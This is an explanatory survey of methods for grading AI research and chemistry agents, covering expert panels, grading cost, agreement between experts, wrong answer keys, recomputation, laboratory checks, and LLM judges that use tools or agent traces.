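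The scientists could also answer "unsure" at first. Mitchener and colleagues reviewed those answers, and if they found a statement badly worded or incomplete, they clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This was sensible because some sentences can't be understood outside their report, but it also let the developers of Kosmos improve some of its statements before the final grade.

The same study's abstract includes a much weaker expert judgement. Seven academic groups that had worked with Edison estimated that the findings from a full run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. An estimate based on counting the papers and analyses in a run gave 4.1 months. The 79.4% figure is better evidence because the groups were collaborators and had nothing to check their estimates against.

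### When the graders have already done the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used graders who already knew the research question being tested. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the agent's manuscript as if for the conference.

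The reviewers rejected both manuscripts, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agent had handled all the engineering, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but it dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the second project, on detecting when the data given to a model has changed, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that none could work. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

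AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, including this one, but they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. The agent's own reviewer mostly returned "Weak Reject" for work that the experts rejected outright, and one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The AI rejections also don't show that these reviewers can recognise good research, because both manuscripts were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

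The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, had their own preferred answers, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases could easily get a borderline paper rejected, but they are a less convincing explanation here because the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft either, and both manuscripts broke the conference's page limit.

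In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of review on a larger set of 117 agent-written computer science papers. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to another major conference in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also used AI reviewers that could inspect the agents' files, and a review led by people, and concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top venue. Part of the gap between that conclusion and the manuscript-only scores comes from seeing the files, so it can't all be attributed to human expertise.

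### Hours and pay

If three experts each spend 30 minutes grading every answer, comparing two systems on 100 tasks takes 600 grades (100 × 2 × 3), or 300 hours. That is nearly two months of full-time work for one person, not counting the time needed to recruit the experts, write the rubrics and settle disagreements.

Thirty minutes may be optimistic, since an expert in GDPval took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time. For *ProfBench* (2025), whose tasks also need professional knowledge, each expert wrote a task and its rubric and then graded models' answers. Shorter jobs include comparing two peer reviews for contradictions (*When Reviews Disagree*, 2026), checking exam-style questions that include images (*MRMR*, 2025), and checking conversations with AI tutors (*SafeTutors*, 2026).

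| Study | Work | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | First grading of a task | 109 minutes | $86, estimated from median wages |
| *ProfBench* | Task, rubric of 15–60 criteria and grading | 10–20 hours | Often above normal pay in the profession |
| *When Reviews Disagree* | One pair of peer reviews | 30–40 minutes | Doctoral research assistant's wage |
| *MRMR* | One question | 10 minutes, plus 4 to validate | $7 an hour |
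| *SafeTutors* | One tutoring conversation | 6 minutes | $5 an hour for undergraduates |

*SafeTutors* paid doctoral students $15 an hour for a later stage of checking. Pay varies widely, partly because "expert" covers everyone from a chemistry undergraduate to a lawyer with 15 years in practice.

At the *ProfBench* rate, 100 tasks take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the *ProfBench* criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so rubrics need revision after the first draft.

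GDPval's open set has 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At just over an hour each, these would take one person about a year. The $86 for 109 minutes is roughly $47 an hour, so the grading would cost at least $93,000 per model. Patwardhan and colleagues say median wages probably understate what such experienced people earn.

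By contrast, the language-model judges in *K-Bench* made 4,806 assessments, opening an average of four files for each, at a total cost of $996.99, or about 21 cents per assessment. An expert's first grading of a GDPval task costs about 400 times as much. Even allowing for differences between the tasks, few evaluators can afford to have experts grade everything.

Evaluators with little money can review a few papers in depth or rely on volunteers. Kirgis and colleagues chose depth. Each review took days of work, so they could study only two papers. Tang, Sun and colleagues used volunteers in *FARS* (2026) to review 166 machine-learning papers written by their system. The volunteers supplied 282 reviews in about three weeks, but 26 papers got none. Two of the named reviewers are also authors of the study, which is a potential conflict of interest.

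Tang and colleagues also asked reviewers to disclose any help from a language model, and *ProfBench* banned such help. An expert short of time may be tempted to paste an answer into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. If many experts do this, a later study that compares a language-model judge with "expert" grades will partly be comparing the judge with another language model.

### How often experts agree

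In GDPval, experts saw two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, and ranked them. A grade H is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

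The five-point gap is larger than it looks because coin tosses would give 50%, so the experts were only about 21 points above chance and the automated grader about 16. The automated grader also agreed less with the experts on work by the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured those models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for GDPval.

A second group of experts also rated tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert judged the model's work to be better. Whether a 2025 model "lost" a particular task therefore depends a good deal on who graded it.

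*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the GDPval tasks with a language-model judge instead of the experts. Three such judges gave the same verdict on 72.3–77.2% of comparisons. Those figures count only exact matches, so they can't be compared directly with the experts' 70.8%.

Studies closer to science also find moderate agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better research report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, almost the same as in GDPval. Kappa was 0.476 for science and technology and 0.348 for the arts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, though kappa was only 0.28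 because most criticisms were correct. They agreed on how significant a criticism was in just 59.9% of cases.

Disagreement of this size can obscure the effect that a study is designed to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared agents with and without extra instructions on a lung cancer task. The instructions raised the experts' average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings differed by 0.67 points on average. The paper rightly describes its findings as exploratory.

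Language-model judges also look good by comparison when experts disagree with one another, as they did on *PRBench*. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), medical experts checked which claims an answer contained. Their average kappa with one another was 0.48, and the judges' kappas with them were 0.55 and 0.59. Judges can agree more with experts than the experts do with one another without knowing more. Suppose a strict expert passes 40 of 100 answers, and a lenient one passes the same 40 and 40 others. They agree on 60. A judge that passes the first 40 and half of the others agrees with each expert on 80, because its strictness falls between theirs. The study set minimum levels of expert agreement in advance, and its panel fell below them. It did not claim that its judges were better than the experts.

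### What experts miss

Most experts cannot recompute everything they read. An average Kosmos report has three or four main findings. Each finding has about 25 claims and rests on eight or nine runs of the agent's analysis and search tools. Mitchener and colleagues assume a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis. If most of those runs were analyses, redoing them could take up to 72 hours per report. Ordinary peer review doesn't attempt this. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

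Conferences also struggle to match papers with reviewers who know the subject. According to Kirgis and colleagues, automated matching often sends papers to reviewers who are inexperienced or work on something else. NeurIPS tested its process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An agent-written paper accepted through such a process may have been lucky, especially if its developers submitted many papers and reported only one.

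Polish affects experts too. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for errors and bad formatting, experts' preference for its work rose by 5 percentage points. Black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. A client has good reason to care about that. A panel meant to decide whether a synthesis works does not, and it should grade correctness separately from presentation. (Some of the gain may have been real accuracy, since the prompt asked for that as well.)

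Some evaluators limit grading time to guard against fatigue. *SIQA* (2026), which had people rate scientific images, limited sessions to about an hour, with at least half an hour's rest afterwards. *When Reviews Disagree* capped the work at six hours a day. These limits are precautions and don't show how much accuracy a tired grader loses. An evaluator could measure that by including some answers twice, early and late, and checking whether the same expert gives the same grade. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions to check whether its annotators were consistent with themselves, but five is too few to say much about any one person.

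### Giving the expert the last word

Some evaluators let a language-model judge grade first and an expert overrule it. *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (Liu, Bie and colleagues, 2026) does this with ChemJudge, a test of 471 chemistry questions. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts each answer at 10 points and takes off one for every hallucination (a false or invented statement), or all 10 if the answer is irrelevant. Doctoral researchers in inorganic, organic, physical and analytical chemistry then review the results blind, looking for hallucinations themselves and checking the judge's deductions, and their verdict stands if they disagree with the judge. By this measure, a small chemistry model that Liu and colleagues trained hallucinated 79.46% less than the model it was based on.

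The override can correct a judge that praises bad chemistry, as EvaluatorGPT did. It saves little expert time, because an expert still has to read the answers. It also makes an expert's mistakes final, because Liu and colleagues treat the expert's judgement as "the immutable ground truth". Their rule doesn't settle what happens when two experts disagree. An expert who sees the judge's deductions before forming an opinion may also simply accept them. Recording the expert's own grade before showing the deductions would be safer.

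### Mistakes and open questions

When two experts disagree, one of them may simply have made a mistake. If one chemist passes GPT-4's route to Takemoto's catalyst and another fails it, the second can point to the missing dimethylamino group, and the first should change the grade. Adjudication works well when the error can be shown like this. An expert who grades the same answer differently on two occasions has also made a mistake, or was guessing.

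Other disagreements remain even after experts discuss the evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered questions about papers on microbes that may cause cancer. On 26 of 336 multiple-choice items, every expert gave a different answer. All 26 were about whether the findings apply to African populations, whether the sample was large enough, or whether the paper met certain criteria for a microbe causing cancer. Complete disagreement was more common on rating scales (19 of 96), especially for the overall score on those criteria. Scientists can know all the facts in a paper and still disagree about how large a sample needs to be. Some of these experts may also have interpreted the criteria differently, which better instructions could fix.

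Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a scientific question is open. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* reports much higher agreement on sepsis (0.75, where 1 is perfect) than on immunology (0.20). This gap doesn't show that immunology is less settled, because the experts mostly disagreed about whether an answer stated a claim at all, and the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims.

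To tell a missed error from a real disagreement, evaluators need each expert's original grade and reasons. *ProCARE* (2026), a study of automated medical data analysis, stores every reviewer's score separately before averaging. A majority vote alone doesn't preserve this information. In the comparison of research reports, the three experts were unanimous on only 57.8% of pairs, so a majority label would hide a dissenting expert in about two cases out of five. If the dissenter missed an error, the majority label is fine. If the experts have the same evidence and still disagree, an evaluator should report the split or leave the item out of any score meant to measure correct answers.

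## Checking answers by recomputation, reference data and experiment

Some features of a synthesis, such as whether its ingredients contain nitrogen, can be checked without relying on opinion, even when experts disagree about whether the synthesis is a good one. Ground-truth checks on a chemistry answer range from reading a line of text, which takes a fraction of a second, to making the compound in a laboratory. The faster checks catch fewer kinds of mistake, so it makes sense to run them first and keep the slower ones for answers that pass.

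### Parsing the structure

The easiest check is whether a SMILES string describes a possible molecule. A parser such as the open-source program RDKit rejects the string if a ring or bracket is left open or an atom has more bonds than it can form. If a model leaves out the final 1 in the string for DEET, the ring never closes and the parser reports an error.

Many wrong answers are correctly formatted. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) asked language models which starting materials would make each of 50 molecules. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a valid structure 84% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90% of the time, but neither model matched the recorded starting materials for any of the molecules.

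A parser can also reject the right molecule because of a formatting error. In one trial, an agent had to say whether a compound has side effects on the liver and bile ducts. It typed the label "SMILES:" in front of the compound's structure string, and two tools in a row reported an invalid structure. The agent then asked a general-purpose language model about compounds with loosely similar parts, received a long warning about possible liver damage, and answered yes, but the reference answer was no. Software that strips such labels before parsing would have avoided both the tool errors and the fallback to the language model.

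### Comparing with a reference answer

When a correct answer is on record, a program can compare the model's answer with it. If the answers are molecules written as SMILES strings, the program first converts both to a standard form, since one molecule can be written as several different strings. Checking an answer this way costs almost nothing, so tests can be large. ChemBench, from *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, has 2,788 question–answer pairs, compared with 14 tasks in the ChemCrow study. It accepts any system that returns text, including one with tools.

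Exact matching works well for questions with a single right answer, such as a molecular formula, but poorly for retrosynthesis, where several routes can be correct. IBM's robot made DEET from diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, but a chemist can also start from 3-methylbenzoic acid and add a reagent to activate it. If the reference answer lists the acid, an exact-match program marks the chloride route wrong, even though it has worked in a real reactor.

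Some benchmarks therefore also report Tanimoto similarity. Software lists the small structural features of two molecules, then divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. Two molecules with 20 and 25 features, 15 of them shared, have a similarity of 15 / (20 + 25 − 15), or 50%. On the 50 retrosynthesis questions, Yu and colleagues' agent matched the recorded answer 42% of the time but had an average similarity of 78%, which means many of its other answers were close to the recorded ones.

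A close miss may or may not work in the laboratory. The acid and the chloride differ in one small group, and both lead to DEET. Moving the methyl group one place around the ring is also a small change, but it gives the wrong product.

### ChemToolAgent, where tools helped on some tasks and hurt on others

Yu and colleagues thought ChemCrow's evaluation was too narrow to show when tools help. They improved 6 of its tools, added 16 new ones and called the result ChemToolAgent, which has 29 tools and works in the same loop as ChemCrow. They ran both agents on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave each model the same questions without tools. A model's tool gain is its score with tools minus its score without them, under the same grader.

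The questions were either specialised or general. Each specialised task had 50 questions that required operations on molecules, such as predicting a reaction's product. The general questions resembled exam questions, and the hardest 93 came from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice set. The table shows selected results with GPT-4o, as percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No tools | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent |
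|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 72 | 78 |
| Find the starting materials | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| Turn a SMILES string into a systematic name | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict side effects | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| College calculation problems | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

ChemToolAgent's tools raised scores by 66 points on predicting reaction products but lowered them by 6.7 points on GPQA chemistry, so tools can look essential or harmful depending on which questions the evaluator picks.

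Several of these gaps are too small to mean much alone. The gap between 72% and 78% is three answers out of 50, and the GPQA loss is about six questions out of 93. The overall pattern on exams is more convincing, because across two models and three exams, ChemCrow scored below the model alone in all six comparisons and ChemToolAgent did so in five. The exception was ChemToolAgent with Claude on calculation problems, where the agent often ran Python and scored 65.9%, against 60.7% for Claude alone. The loss on school and college questions is probably overstated, because Yu and colleagues had removed questions that every model answered correctly in early runs.

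A chemistry expert and two doctoral students then looked for the cause of each failure by ChemToolAgent running on GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, they traced over 99% of 102 errors to the tools, mostly neural networks that sometimes predict wrongly. On the school and college questions, they traced over 90% of 64 errors to the model's reasoning.

One of those questions asks what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. The agent correctly calculated the amounts with Python and wrote that the rubidium needed less bromine than was available, but then wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model from the problem. If so, worked examples can reduce the distraction. With five examples in the prompt, ChemToolAgent on Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on these questions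 and overtook Claude alone, which scored 78.6% with examples. The GPT-4o version also improved but stayed behind its base model.

The large gains on reactions reflect the tools more than the agent. Specialised reaction models run without a language model scored 78% on products and 42% on starting materials, the same as ChemToolAgent on GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude made almost no difference. These tasks measured whether the agent picked the right tool and copied the result.

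Those figures could be slightly off for two reasons. IBM supplied the reaction tools, and Yu and colleagues could not determine whether IBM's training data included the test questions. They argue that any leak was small, because a similar model retrained on known data scored about the same. The error analysis may also attribute too many failures to the tools, since it counts a workable set of starting materials as a failure if it differs from the recorded one.

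GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are models from 2024, so these results are out of date. A stronger language model should make fewer errors like the one about rubidium, and its gain from tools on exams could rise or fall. It can't make a reaction predictor more accurate, though a good enough model might learn when to distrust the predictor's output.

### Wrong answer keys

Every score in the table depends on the reference answers being right. Few benchmarks have two separately corrected versions, but the school and college questions come from one that does. Yu and colleagues used only items that appear in both versions, and they reviewed by hand any on which the versions disagreed.

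*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,500 very hard questions from experts in dozens of subjects and describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published literature. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

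The exam's developers then did their own check and estimated the error rate at about 18%. The two audits presumably differed in what they counted as an error, since "misleading" is partly a matter of judgement. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) also closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible.

If 29% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 71%, or 82% if 18% are wrong. A model that makes the same mistake as the question's author gets a point. Choosing test questions that models fail also tends to collect wrong keys, because a good model's correct answers to those questions are marked wrong.

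Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, language models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the formatting or the worked solution, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

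Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the revised exam. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose question or answer had changed. No model in the published table overtook another, although top-ranked Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. In this case, the faulty answer keys distorted the scores much more than the ranking.

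Some of the rise could be an artefact. Zhai and colleagues used models to find suspicious answer keys and suggest repairs. If the experts leaned towards the models' answers, scores would go up whether or not the new keys were right. The team also works at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models tested. Experts had the final say on every revision, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

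It takes less work to find wrong answer keys by reviewing only the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with statistics exams, flagging any multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In a high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice questions had wrong keys. The method misses a wrong key if it matches several models' answers.

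Simple arithmetic is enough to show that some answer keys are wrong. One chemistry question in *Humanity's Last Exam* gave masses that could not add up for a complex of three protein molecules and three lipids. Zhai and colleagues corrected the total to 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), which leaves 1,501 daltons for each lipid, a mass that fits cardiolipin.

### Recalculating the number

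Programs count the atoms in a molecule far more reliably than unaided language models. Given a SMILES string, GPT-4o alone produced the correct molecular formula in 8% of trials. ChemToolAgent scored 100% because its tools include a program that counts the atoms.

Similar calculations expose many of the errors in the ChemCrow study. GPT-4 missed the first four of these as judge.

| Mistake | Calculation that exposes it |
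|---|---|
| Making paracetamol from phenol and acetic anhydride | Count nitrogen atoms: none in the ingredients, one in the product |
| Getting ethyl isovalerate from isoamyl acetate and ethanol | Count carbon atoms: 9 before the reaction, 12 after it |
| The six-step route to Takemoto's catalyst | Count nitrogen atoms: 2 in the building blocks, 3 in the product |
| Giving hydroquinone the name catechol | Convert the name into a structure and compare |
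| Comparing atorvastatin's cost with its ingredients' prices | Convert all prices to the same amount of drug |

For Takemoto's catalyst, the count has to leave out solvents and bases, because some of them contain nitrogen that doesn't end up in the product. Someone has to write that rule, so even this check requires a little knowledge of chemistry.

Human authors make such slips too. In the published procedure for Takemoto's catalyst, Bran and colleagues list 0.3 ml of a one-molar solution as 3 millimoles. That volume contains 0.3 millimoles, which is also the amount in ChemCrow's instructions.

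Recalculation only helps if it starts again from the question. In another exam question from the ChemToolAgent study, the agent had to find the frequency difference between two carbon signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. It multiplied 51.2 parts per million by 600 MHz and got 30.7 kHz. The multiplication is right, so a program that repeats it will get the same result. But 600 MHz is the instrument's frequency for hydrogen. Carbon signals appear at about a quarter of that, so the correct answer is 7.73 kHz. Likewise, rerunning the Python code for the rubidium question would confirm every number but miss the wrong conclusion.

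Mathematics has a stricter check in machine-checked proof. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so confident prose can't hide a gap. The program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Chemistry has no axioms from which a program could prove that a reaction will work.

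### Asking a reaction predictor

A model that predicts reaction products is the nearest substitute for running the reaction. An evaluator gives it the proposed starting materials and checks whether it predicts the target molecule. Unlike exact match, this check can accept both the acid and the chloride as starting materials for DEET.

A reaction predictor used as a checker can also reject correct steps. ChemToolAgent's predictor gave the recorded product for 78% of the test reactions. If it were as accurate when checking routes, it would wrongly fail about 22% of correct steps, and a correct six-step route would pass only about 23% of the time (0.78⁶), assuming independent errors. It would probably do better on common reactions. The 78% also doesn't measure how often the predictor approves a reaction that would fail, which is the more dangerous mistake for a grader.

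The check becomes circular if the predictor is closely related to the tool that planned the route. In ChemCrow, the planner, the predictor and the link to the robot all use IBM's RXN4Chemistry service, and the planner and predictor rely on the same type of model. If both have learned the same false pattern, the predictor will confirm the planner's mistake.

Suppose that 20% of planned routes are wrong, and that a reaction predictor used to check them passes 80% of the right ones. If its errors are independent of the planner's and it passes only 10% of the wrong routes, about 3% of the routes it passes are wrong. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner and passes 80% of the wrong routes, 20% of the routes it passes are wrong, the same as before the check. In both cases the evaluator can report that a reaction predictor confirmed the route.

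The robot platform's own validation tests only whether the machine can carry out the instructions, so a procedure can pass and still make the wrong compound.

Other tools can cause the same problem less visibly. One of ChemToolAgent's tools, AiExpert, is the agent's own language model under another name, so its agreement with the agent is weak evidence that an answer is right. Web search can also mislead the agent. When it had to identify which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity (the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron), a search tool returned silicon, and the agent repeated it instead of the correct answer, calcium. A grader that only compares the final answer with the tool output would miss this error because the two match.

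A second, unrelated source would help in such cases, whether a person, a script or a language-model judge consults it. But the sources may disagree, and the grader then has to decide which to trust. For one drug-like molecule, the agent got a 7.85% probability of toxicity from a predictor, while a database search suggested that the molecule was toxic. The agent accepted the database result, but the answer key matched the predictor's.

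### Running the experiment

Experiments avoid much of this circularity because a reaction's outcome doesn't depend on the planner's training data. Bran and colleagues had IBM's robot carry out four of ChemCrow's syntheses, which were for DEET and three thiourea catalysts. They analysed a sample of each product with a mass spectrometer, in a mode that measures molecules that have picked up an extra proton.

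| Compound | Reported calculated value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| DEET | 192 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 501 | 501.02 |
| Ricci's catalyst | 421 | 421.08 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | 413 | 413.14 |

The first three values are right for the molecule plus a proton, but the fourth, for Takemoto's catalyst, is not. The catalyst's formula, C₁₇H₂₁F₆N₃S, gives a mass of 413.14 for the molecule alone and 414.14 with the proton. The reported figure matches the molecule alone to two decimal places, so this is most likely a labelling slip, though the supplement contains no explanation.

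The four results are good evidence that ChemCrow could turn a short request into a procedure that a robot could run and that yielded a compound of the expected mass. They are stronger evidence than any grader's opinion of a written route. But the published procedures for the robot runs give no yields or purities, so a reader can't tell whether the product made up most of the mixture or only a small part of it. Measuring mass also can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. This matters for Takemoto's catalyst because the procedure describes its starting amine only as "trans", which covers both mirror-image forms.

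All four compounds were already known, so the experiments don't test whether ChemCrow can plan a route that no chemist has published. They also don't compare ChemCrow with GPT-4 working alone, because Bran and colleagues report no robot runs of GPT-4's unaided routes. The experts' preference for ChemCrow therefore rests only on their grading.

The dye ChemCrow proposed was a harder test because the molecule was new. ChemCrow had fitted its statistical model to 20,247 combinations of dyes and solvents, and the model predicted peak absorption with a root-mean-square error of 37 nanometres. Software generated candidate molecules from materials in the laboratory and removed any that already appeared in patents or in PubChem, a public chemical database. That left 35 candidates, and chemists made one.

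They identified the dye by nuclear magnetic resonance as well as by mass, so the evidence for its structure is much stronger than it was for the robot's products. The reported masses differ, with 422.5159 calculated and 422.1418 measured, because the calculated figure uses average atomic masses, which mix the isotopes of each element, while a mass spectrometer separates them. Recalculating with the most common isotopes gives 422.1421, almost exactly the measured value. An automatic check that compared the measurement with the published calculated mass, using a tight tolerance, would have rejected the right molecule.

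The dye absorbed at 336 nanometres instead of the intended 369. This error is within the model's typical range, so the model performed about as well as its test score suggested. But one molecule can't show that the model chose well. The three most similar dyes in the training data absorb at 347, 351 and 415 nanometres, and their average is 371, close to the target. If most of the 35 candidates absorb near 350, picking one at random would have worked as well. To find out, chemists would have to make several more of the candidates, including some that the model ranked low.

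## Giving the judge tools and the agent's full record

Before a program can check an answer, someone has to decide which check it needs. A language-model judge can both choose the check and run it if it can call software such as a structure parser, a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. Evaluators can also show the judge the agent's trace along with the final answer, and they often provide both tools and trace. Tools help the judge find out whether a claim is true, and the trace shows where the claim came from. For example, an agent may invent a boiling point that happens to be right, or accurately copy a wrong one from a faulty database.

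### Grading one claim

Suppose a judge grades ChemCrow's conclusion that buying atorvastatin is cheaper than making it. The judge first extracts the claim and rewrites it to make sense on its own, as the fact-checking tool does in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). The rewritten claim might be "a given amount of atorvastatin costs less to buy than to make".

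The judge then chooses a check, which for this claim is a calculation with prices and amounts it can take from the trace. It divides the ingredients' total of $91 by the drug's price of $6 per milligram and gets about 15 mg. Buying the drug is therefore cheaper only if the ingredients yield less than about 15 mg of it. ChemCrow's argument left out the yield, so the judge marks the conclusion as unsupported, without having to decide which option is cheaper.

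Without the trace, a judge with a calculator might not have the amounts. Even with both, it could run the wrong check. If it only added up the ingredient prices again, it would get $91 and pass the answer.

### Testing the two repairs separately

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested giving the judge tools and giving it the agent's full record, each with and without the other, though on software rather than science. Three coding agents running on GPT-4o attempted 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three experts graded the results and then debated their differences until they agreed.

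The plain judge based its decision on the text in its prompt. The agentic judge could use tools to map a project's files, find the relevant ones and read them. It did not run the code, so its tools only helped it find evidence. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' consensus, in percent.

| Agent under test | Plain judge | Plain judge with trace | Agentic judge | Agentic judge with trace | Average single expert |
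|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2 | 68.9 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3 | 71.9 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| OpenHands | 60.4 | 70.8 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

Tools improved agreement for all three agents. The trace made little difference to the agentic judge. It raised the plain judge's agreement on two agents but lowered it by 15 points on MetaGPT.

The likely reason is that the plain judge passed more requirements for every agent when it had the trace: 29% instead of 19% for MetaGPT, 39% instead of 13% for GPT-Pilot, and 43% instead of 11% for OpenHands. The experts passed 22%, 45% and 43%. Without the trace, the judge had been far too strict with the two better agents, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, so leniency helped there and hurt on MetaGPT. With the trace, its pass rate for OpenHands almost exactly matched the experts', but it still disagreed with them on 29% of the individual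 requirements, which a comparison of totals would not show.

Adding modules to the agentic judge did not always help. Zhuge and colleagues dropped one that remembered earlier verdicts, because one wrong verdict led to others, and a planning module that proved unstable. The agentic judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the plain judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. The experts spent 86.5 hours, or $1,297.50 at an assumed $15 an hour, which is low for expert pay. These results date from 2024 and cover projects of a few hundred lines of code, with traces that people had collected by hand.

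### Judges that search and run code

In Findeis and colleagues' system, a language model first decides whether web search, code execution or a maths checker would help compare two answers. It runs the tools it chose and picks the better answer using their results. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

The benefit of tools depended heavily on the task and on the judge used for comparison. In one test, the judge had to choose between two long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. With a short prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A longer prompt, which asked GPT-4o to write its own answer first, achieved most of that gain without tools, reaching 78%, and adding tools raised this only to 80%.

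On hard programming problems, tools raised the same long-prompt judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%. On hard maths problems, the tool-using versions reached only about 56%, and the long-prompt judge without tools scored higher. Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple programming tasks, where strong judges already scored above 97%.

A judge that has a tool may not use it well. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write and run Python code while judging. During training, a correct verdict earned full reward only if the output was in the right format and the judge made at most three tool calls, with no code errors. A correct verdict that failed any of these conditions earned a tenth of the reward, and a wrong verdict earned nothing. The table shows the percentage of pairs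 in which an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer.

| Type of question | No tool | Tool without training | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Simple programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |

One instruction required a letter written in capitals that used "o" at least 40 times. The untrained model without tools counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second. The trained judge's code counted 58 and 60, and showed that the second answer was not all in capitals.

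Training could have improved the judge even without a tool, so Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version that could run code did better on reasoning and precise instructions, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

The science score barely changed, presumably because Python can't supply a missing fact about chemistry or biology. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge did improve on science after training, from 35.0% to 61.7%, while access to the tool without training raised its score only to 35.9%. But it started well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so training may have corrected some other fault.

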